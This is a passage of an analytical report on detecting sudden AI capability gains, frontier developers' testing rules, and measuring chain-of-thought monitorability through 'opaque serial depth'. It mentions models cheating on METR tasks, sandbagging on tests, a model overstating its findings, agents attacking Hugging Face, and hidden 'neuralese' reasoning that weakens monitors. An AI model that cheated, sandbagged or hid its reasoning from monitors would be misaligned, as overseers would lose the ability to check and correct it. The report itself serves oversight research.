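On real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 afterwards. This is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold threshold they used in their simulations, so the arrival of reasoning models would not have counted as a detection under that rule. When they added sparser data from before 2023, the estimated acceleration fell to about 1.7 times.

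Epoch AI later extended the ECI back to December 2021 and estimated that growth sped up by about 90% after April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and the size of the acceleration depends on them because they help determine the earlier growth rate.

The date is odd, since OpenAI did not preview o1 until September 2024. The shape of the fitted curve may be partly responsible. It consists of two lines that have to meet, so it cannot jump. If capability jumped in September, the second line may have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six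 months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures Epoch tried, including the ECI, two separate lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate is still uncertain, but the evidence for acceleration on these measures is strong.

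The fourth measure, from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such settings, which might explain the result. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Capability in other kinds of work may have accelerated less.

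The break is also clearer in hindsight than it would have been at the time. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from the start of September 2024, just before o1 was released, and found that it would have underestimated the following year's scores only slightly.

### Measuring capability in hours

The *time horizon* is a second way to look for a break. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives each model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at four hours, the midpoint between one and sixteen on a logarithmic scale.

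Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so a break appears as a change in slope, which means the doubling time has changed. In METR's original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI finds that this growth accelerated by 40% from October 2024. The acceleration is smaller than the one in the ECI but began at about the same time.

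The two measures generally agree. Ho and colleagues could account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon from a model's ability score alone. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both measures depend heavily on programming. If developers trained models more heavily on programming tasks, both trend lines would bend without an equal change in other skills.

Hours are easier to interpret than index points, but someone has to measure or estimate how long the tasks take people. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the version of its test released in January 2026, and it estimated the rest. Changing the mix of tasks also changes the trend somewhat.

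The test is running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Joel Becker of METR said he and his colleagues were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

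Cheating by models makes the problem worse. In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings, which would take a year and a half if the horizon doubles every four months. The choice of scoring method could therefore hide a doubling in the pace of progress for many months, or create the appearance of one.

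### Anthropic's test of its own models

Developers can avoid some of these delays by testing models before release. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document it published about the model's testing, includes a section on capability trends. A summary of that card, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the method. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

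According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the card, the ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research. The range was wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. If a model gets nearly everything right, small differences in its score correspond to large differences in estimated ability, for the same reason that the imaginary easy benchmark could not separate GPT-4o from o1-high.

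Anthropic's next card, for Claude Opus 4.7, indicated how much the apparent break depended on one model. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier frontier models, which had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual error. Since Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, it did not advance the frontier and had no effect on the slope ratio. An observer could read these scores as the start of a faster trend or as one exceptional model.

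Outside analysts disagreed about whether there had been a jump. Benjamin Todd wrote that others thought Mythos was on trend in Epoch's index, while Anthropic's version of the index appeared to show six months of progress in just over two months. A reader objected that both claims came from the same Anthropic data. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones because the two sets share few models and tests. Outsiders also cannot rerun Anthropic's internal benchmarks to settle the question.

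The break became clearer with more models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the overall acceleration at 1.7 times. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

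Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because it included unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest that Mythos was a single step and the pace otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that outsiders struggle to judge how fast research is moving because most of it happens inside the leading companies.

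METR cautions that Anthropic's internal index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes any later acceleration look larger. If the true earlier rate were 20% higher than the estimate, a ratio of 1.9 between the later and earlier rates would fall to about 1.6.

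### From a break to its cause

Anthropic credited the Mythos jump to human research, while METR attributed most of the acceleration it found to the use of AI. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. A larger training run, a better training method, more inference compute or more practice on the kinds of task in the index could each steepen the trend by the same amount. A better harness could too, if the testers don't keep it constant.

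To choose among the causes, an observer needs a separate record of each one. Because Anthropic had shared its compute figures, METR could say with confidence that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The remaining causes were harder to separate. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can do little to check the estimate.

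A regulator can learn from a trend break that something has changed and which company to question, but not what the new method is. The break appears only after developers have built and tested models that use the method. METR published its estimate in November 2026, about thirteen months after the faster period began, and some of the models it was based on were still unavailable to the public.

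## What prompts developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities

A trend line can only include models that somebody has tested. General benchmarks are easy to run, but specialists need time to find out whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Developers don't run those tests on every version of every model. They have rules for deciding when a model has changed enough to need them, and a qualitative shift that doesn't trigger a test under those rules may go unexamined.

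The rules for when to test are part of frontier safety policies, in which companies describe which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they will look for them, and what safeguards they will add if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces these policies to a proposal METR made in 2023 and lists twelve developers that have one.

### Multiples and months

The first policies linked tests to effective compute, so that better methods would count as well as more operations. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold increase. According to the change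 log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also required a new assessment after three months of post-training improvements, and extended that interval to six months in October 2024.

Anthropic originally wanted its tests to leave a 6× buffer: a model that passed should stay short of the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The next tests were due after a fourfold increase, which left some room for error. Google DeepMind set its alarm levels to trigger early for the same reason.

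A buffer works only if capability rises smoothly between one round of tests and the next. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that its techniques did not allow it to predict one with confidence anyway. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capability was improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that reasoning fails if there is a qualitative shift. Anthropic also concluded that the three-month interval had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

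### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since dropped the multiples, and OpenAI links its tests to stages of development and release.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets deadlines for publishing risk analyses rather than for starting tests. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which includes test results, every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must do so within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the Risk Reports.

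Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. When a post-training run for a later version of the same model is complete, staff first check that version for "meaningful new capabilities" or a material rise in performance. They look at its origin, its size, the types of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. A full assessment follows only if they also believe the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

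OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for tests during development and before release. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training, which let it release better models more often. It therefore planned quick tests to keep up with these releases and periodic deeper tests to check the quick ones. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

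### A better method at the same compute

Suppose a company trains a successor to its best model with the same number of operations, but a new training method makes the successor as capable as a conventionally trained model that used five times as many. The successor's physical compute is the same as its predecessor's, but its effective compute is five times higher.

| Rule | Would it prompt tests? | When | Whose judgement |
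|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Once staff recognise the gain or the breakthrough | Staff who assess the method |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Not through the 6× rule | After three months of fine-tuning progress | Staff who estimate the gain |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes, through the 4× rule | Once staff estimate the gain, or after six months of improvements | Staff who estimate the gain |
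| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes | During development and before release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Yes for a new model, perhaps for a new version | Before external release | Internal reviewers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, if it judges the model significantly more capable or risky | At public release, or within 30 days of its decision on an internal model | Anthropic itself |

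The older rules would have worked less well in practice than they appear to here. A developer has to measure what a model can do before it can know that a method is worth a fivefold increase in compute, so the trigger for testing itself depended on a kind of test. A company that counted only physical operations would have seen no increase and waited until the next scheduled test.

The current rules start from capability instead, but somebody still has to notice that capability has risen. If the company treated the successor as a new version of an existing model, Google DeepMind's first check would find nothing unusual in its size, and staff would have to detect the change from benchmark scores. A method that improved only one narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software, might barely change those scores, and staff would then have little reason to order a full assessment.

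The rules are also weaker for models that a company uses only internally. Google DeepMind tests various saved versions of a model (checkpoints) "as appropriate" throughout development, but its firm requirement applies to external release. Anthropic's 30-day deadline does not cover chemical and biological weapons, so the company could keep using a model internally after it became much better at biology, and the policy would not require a published analysis of that risk. The 30 days also begin only when Anthropic makes its own decision about the model, and that decision has no deadline.

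OpenAI's rule can apply before a model is released. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the highest level of cybersecurity danger in its framework. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for each stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at external release.

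### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has an exercise called The Last Ones in which a model attacks a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps. In AISI's first evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint under the same name. It finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. It was also the first model to complete a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

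Ten attempts per version is a small sample. If the two versions were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts on The Last Ones succeeded, the newer version would get at least six of those successes by luck about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. A regulator who ordered tests only when a developer announced a new model would have missed this jump, and one who relied on a compute threshold would almost certainly have missed it too.

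Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected companies access to Mythos for defensive work. Logan Graham, who heads the project, said that Anthropic shipped the newer version when the project began. AISI's first published result therefore described a weaker model than the one those companies received. METR had also tested an early version, during a limited period in March 2026, so its time-horizon estimate of at least 16 hours may be too low for the later version.

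### Abilities that tests miss

Even a well-timed test can understate a model's capabilities. Anthropic's first-year review acknowledged that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason in writing or giving it several tries and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Repetition alone can make a large difference, since a model that solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may get more out of the same model later. The underestimate is likely to be largest just after a new training method appears, while testers still use techniques developed for older models.

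Tests can also become less informative as models improve. If a model fails a task much easier than a real attack, that is good evidence that it could not carry out the attack. Passing is much weaker evidence that it could, and OpenAI notes that passing its tests does not establish that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Once a model passes every test, the developer has to rely on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out one of its thresholds for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

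Requiring a higher success rate can keep a test useful for longer. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon of the early Mythos version was under four hours, well within METR's measuring range. But Zvi points out that no model scores well at 95%, because models still struggle with some of the tasks, including quick ones. At that level, the result depends heavily on which tasks METR chose.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI uses the term *sandbagging* for test performance that differs significantly from performance under real conditions, making the test invalid. Its framework calls for elicitation that overcomes the problem or, failing that, a cautious estimate of the most the model could do. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If it does, a low score will be weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

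Abilities that nobody thought to test for are the hardest to catch. Google DeepMind bases its danger levels on the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if, among other conditions, the company can identify a plausible path to severe harm and find tests that track it. An unforeseen ability can't meet those conditions until somebody notices it.

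The companies make some allowance for surprises. Google DeepMind looks for new areas of risk and monitors its models after release, while OpenAI keeps a second list of capabilities that it studies but does not yet track as closely. In late 2026 OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR, access to internal resources such as checkpoints, source code and training data. It hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A jump in general benchmark scores can also prompt a search for unknown abilities, although it gives little indication of which ones to test for.

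### The case for direct tests

Despite these faults, no measure of compute, cost or design can replace a test. Those measures give reasons to expect a capability, whereas a model that completes a 32-step attack has demonstrated one. Most testing errors, including weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance and untested skills, also make a model look less capable than it is. A success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure, unless the model cheated or had already seen the answers.

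Tests also give regulators the detail they need to decide which safeguards to demand. XBOW, a security company, found Mythos Preview extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at confirming that a suspected flaw was exploitable. The model also tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

Evidence from real use is the main alternative to tests on simulated networks. Graham said that within a few weeks of receiving Mythos, Anthropic's partners had found many thousands of vulnerabilities that they estimated to be of high or critical severity. Such evidence is closer to what people care about than results from any simulated network, but it is available only after people have the model.

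AISI learned of the stronger Mythos version by testing again. Regulators could require developers to repeat a small, fixed set of tests on every major checkpoint, including those in internal use, whether or not the developer believes anything has changed. OpenAI already uses quick tests to keep up with frequent releases, so the extra work may be manageable. A fixed set would detect sudden gains in known skills, but specialists would still have to look for new skills.

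## Measuring a new architecture: the case of GPT-6 Astra

A test shows what a finished model can do, but not what design produced the result. Heim and Koessler considered architecture as a measure for regulators and set it aside as too hard to quantify. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to quantify one part of it, the amount of computation a model can do before it has to write something people can read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, shows why a regulator might want such a number.

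Since o1, leading models have worked on hard problems by writing notes for themselves, known as a *chain of thought*. Developers read these notes, usually with the help of another model, to check whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought and its actions. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described the chain of thought as a valuable but fragile aid to safety. They argued in part that a transformer has to write its reasoning down when a task needs a long series of steps, because it has no other way to carry them out. A model with a different architecture could carry out those steps without writing them down.

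### How the design became known

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had just led Redwood's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* quotes him as saying that the lack of a chain of thought would have greatly undermined the investigation.

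Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting confused but, as Hashim points out, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later.

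OpenAI released Astra two days after the report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the new model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that "full-context" monitoring, in which the monitor sees the model's actions as well as its written reasoning, had also become significantly less effective at most output lengths. The training description in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but does not mention recurrent depth.

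### Running the same layers again

A transformer consists of a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers that represent the text so far, transforms them and passes the result up to the next layer. After the top layer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom. The upper layers' results can reach the lower layers only through a written token.

With recurrent depth, some of the layers run several times before the model writes anything. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, gives the example of a model with four layers in which the second and third run three times:

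1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model has the parameters of only four layers, but it reuses them in loops so that the data pass through eight layers of processing. Between loops, the intermediate result remains a list of numbers instead of being written out as text. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese", and people cannot yet read it reliably.

Looping is attractive because it may save compute. Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. But a repeated layer adds less than a new one because it applies the same knowledge again, which Astral Codex Ten compares to giving a mathematician more time rather than more training. Each loop also uses compute, so with a fixed amount, a model that loops more can write fewer tokens. The blog doubts that developers can yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole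 problem, since models learn to reason in writing partly from human examples.

Recurrent depth also makes the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D inaccurate, because the formula applies only when the model uses each parameter once per token. If the four layers in the example are the same size, each token takes twice as many operations as the formula gives, and training takes roughly 12 × N × D. An estimate from chip-hours would still be right, so an unexplained gap between the two estimates could suggest that a model reuses its layers, although a reporting error could also cause one.

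### Two explanations for the fall

Recurrent depth is an obvious possible cause, because a model that can do more computation between tokens has less need to write out its reasoning. The UK's AISI tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics without any chain of thought. Astra's time horizon on these problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card. AISI warned that it had little time for testing and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. It made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Redwood's paper on measuring architecture, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) consider the cause unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

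Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, disagrees. According to Gizmodo, he attributes the fall to the model's greater intelligence rather than to changes in its architecture. This is also plausible, because a better-trained model may do in one pass what used to take several written steps, without any extra layers. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a training method meant to teach a model to fold several steps of its chain of thought into a single pass.

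The AISI result fits either explanation. Korbak and Pachocki have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they are also defending their employer's choices. The cleanest test would be to train two versions of the model that differ only in whether the layers loop, which only OpenAI could do for Astra.

Lower monitorability and higher capability can each occur without the other. A model that learns to write longer and clearer reasoning may become more capable without becoming harder to monitor. A looped model that only matches its predecessor's scores at a lower price would not change the ECI, but it might do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Astra changed in both ways at once, which makes the cause hard to identify.

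If the architecture reduced monitorability, OpenAI could recover some of it by giving up the loops, and regulators could watch for that specific design. If Korbak is right, other developers can expect the same loss as their models improve, whatever architecture they use.

### Counting the steps between readable outputs

Checking Pachocki's claim about depth requires a definition of depth. Layers are hard to use as the unit because it isn't clear what a layer is in an unfamiliar design, or whether a complicated layer should count for more than a simple one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses a measure from the theory of computation. It treats the model as a circuit of small operations, each of which takes one or two numbers, and defines depth as the number of operations on the longest path from input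 to output.

Operations that can happen at the same time do not add to the depth. Adding four numbers takes three additions but only two steps, because the first two additions can run in parallel. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. A wide network can therefore do a lot of arithmetic and still be shallow.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

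- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and replaces any negative result with zero (one step), for a depth of 2.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds them (two steps) and removes negatives (one step), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds them (two steps), for a depth of 3.

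The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

*Opaque serial depth* is the longest such path that does not pass through anything a human can read. If this network ran ten times, each time passing its output to the next run in readable form, its total depth would be 90 but its opaque depth would still be 9. If the outputs were unreadable, the opaque depth would also be 90.

There are usually many circuits that compute the same function, and the formal definition uses the shallowest:

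depth = minimum over circuits (length of the longest path)

It also limits the size of the circuit. Otherwise, somebody could replace any network with a huge table of precomputed answers, which would be shallow but useless as a description of the model. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting each token as readable:

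| Model | Parameters | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of text that the 27B model handles also adds little depth, just 20 steps.

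Other architectures scale very differently. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D is the width of each layer, T is the number of tokens, and T_cot is the number of those tokens in the chain of thought. The last column gives illustrative values for a model with 100 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, including 10,000 in the chain of thought. These values omit constant factors, so only the differences in scale are meaningful.

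| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L × (log T + log D) | 2,900 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.6 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) | 29 million |

A recurrent network, such as the LSTM, carries an unreadable state from each token to the next, so its depth can grow with the length of the text. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final list of numbers back into the first layer instead of choosing a word, so each step of reasoning adds the depth of a complete pass. Recurrent depth, despite its name, is a milder change than either. Running all the layers *k* times before each token makes the model *k* times deeper, but the count starts again once the model writes the token.

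### What counts as readable

These results depend on which steps a person can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that largely to judgement. Redwood's paper, which began as a blog post on 10 September 2026, sets out a rule for deciding it. The resulting measure is *NLS depth*, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

Under this rule, a step counts as readable if pre-training first taught the model to produce material there that humans can understand, such as text, computer code or images, and the developer has not added outputs that have no human meaning. This excludes continuous latent reasoning and abstract chain of thought, a method in which a model reasons in newly invented tokens. The developer also must not retrain the model to use ordinary words as a code for another kind of data. Otherwise, a company could translate neuralese into English-looking text and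 claim that nothing was hidden.

The rule concerns where the outputs come from, not whether anyone can follow them in practice. A developer can therefore work out NLS depth before training, from the architecture, the training plan and how it plans to run the model. This is an advantage over direct tests of monitorability, which require a finished model and may come after the company has spent heavily on it.

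For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, with L for layers, d for width, S for the number of tokens, and each logarithm rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, which gives a depth of 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976 steps. Redwood's detailed calculation gives 1,954. Google DeepMind's figure for the same model is 4,490, mainly because Redwood allows a single step to do more. The two figures differ by a factor of 2.3, more than the factor of two in Pachocki's statement, so a claim about depth is hard to interpret without knowing how the steps were counted.

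Across models whose parameters are publicly available, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers. No such model with a readable chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many would have only about twice the depth. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

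Whether Pachocki's figure represents an unusual increase depends on the comparison. OpenAI released GPT-4 about three and a half years before Astra, and depth growing at 22% a year would double in that time. By that standard, Astra is no deeper than ordinary scaling would have made it. However, publicly available models have not become much deeper in recent years, and OpenAI's later models may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models. Since OpenAI has not published the depth of those models, outsiders can't tell whether Astra was a sudden increase.

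NLS depth does not capture some important changes. It counts a model's notes as readable even if they turn into gibberish during reinforcement learning, or if the developer has trained the model to shorten them. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a measure that they can settle in advance. So if Korbak's explanation is correct, NLS depth would have missed the fall in Astra's monitorability altogether.

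### A proposal for regular reports

Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard with proper technical specifications. A week later, Redwood Research published its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026).

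Under the proposal, companies would report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. They would include internal prototypes, even ones they never plan to release. This matters because research on a new design may be well advanced before the public sees a product. Companies would also share evidence about monitorability for outside review roughly every six months, and possibly whenever a new method produced a much deeper model.

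Outside evaluators would verify the depth figures without seeing the designs. Redwood suggests that they could interview employees and give staff a way to report false statements. To make the figures comparable, a company could express each model's depth as a multiple of a publicly available model's, measuring both by a published method. Pachocki's statement already took this form, but he compared Astra with a model whose design is secret, and nobody outside OpenAI verified the result.

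Companies would also publish a policy explaining which architectures they consider a threat to monitorability and how they would weigh that threat against better performance. OpenAI has done part of this. In its system card, it promises not to accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit, but Gizmodo notes that the company does not explain how it would define that limit.

#### Trade secrets

Redwood concedes that its plan would involve sharing some intellectual property. A single multiple reveals little about a model's design, since a company could double the model's depth by stacking more layers, looping them or changing how they work. But competitors would still learn from a sudden jump that a rival had found something worth scaling up. The plan could spread the designs it is meant to track, although in Astra's case a leak had the same effect.

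Interviews are a good way to protect secrets but a less reliable way to establish facts, because few employees may know the whole architecture, and those who do may own shares in the company. A more reliable check would be to use the open-source calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues built, which computes a bound from a model's code in seconds. An evaluator could watch the company run it and leave with only the result. The evaluator would still need some assurance that the code belonged to the right model, and staff would have to extend the calculator to cover any operation it doesn't support. The company could also include the result in the model reports that some developers already send to the EU's AI Office.

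#### Loose bounds

An upper bound can make a model look deeper than it is, but not shallower. A low figure is therefore reassuring if the calculation is correct, while a high one may be a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has an unusually high NLS depth because it repeats a small balancing calculation many times. This happens twice in each of its 61 layers and adds a depth of about 100 each time, or about 12,200 steps in total. Each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so no serious reasoning could be hidden in it. Sheffield and colleagues regard the result as a flaw in their definition.

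Mamba is a less obvious case. It usually runs as a recurrent network, and counted that way, its depth would grow with every token. But an equivalent circuit does most of the computation in parallel, and by that count Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Two honest evaluators could therefore report very different depths if only one knew of the parallel circuit.

The imprecision largely cancels out when similar designs are compared. Google DeepMind's calculator gives figures 27 to 29% higher than hand calculations for all four Gemma 3 models, so the ratio of the largest model to the smallest is 2.6 either way. A regulator could therefore trust a reported doubling between two ordinary transformers more than the same doubling between a transformer and a design nobody has analysed before. The second comparison matters most for detecting a qualitative shift.

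#### Capability without depth

Many advances would not show up in these reports. Better training data, distillation and better tools can all make a model more capable without adding layers, and a mixture-of-experts design may even reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same method.

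Reasoning training is the most important example. OpenAI's o1 gained much of its ability by writing its reasoning down, and each written token restarts the count of opaque serial depth. The measure would therefore have given a regulator no reason to expect the acceleration of 2024. It is useful for detecting a different kind of shift, in which a model's reasoning stops being readable, and it should work best when a company adopts something like continuous latent reasoning. A thousand unreadable steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, far more than differences in method could account for.

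For smaller changes like Astra's, Redwood suggests a second measure to supplement or replace depth: a model's performance without a chain of thought relative to its overall performance. An observer could calculate one ECI score with written reasoning and one without, then check whether the score without it was rising unusually fast relative to the other. This requires a trained model, and evaluators have no standard way to elicit a model's best performance without written reasoning. But the measure would detect a sharp rise in a model's ability to work without written reasoning, whether the rise came from the architecture or from better training, so a regulator could act on it without first settling the argument about Astra.

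## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

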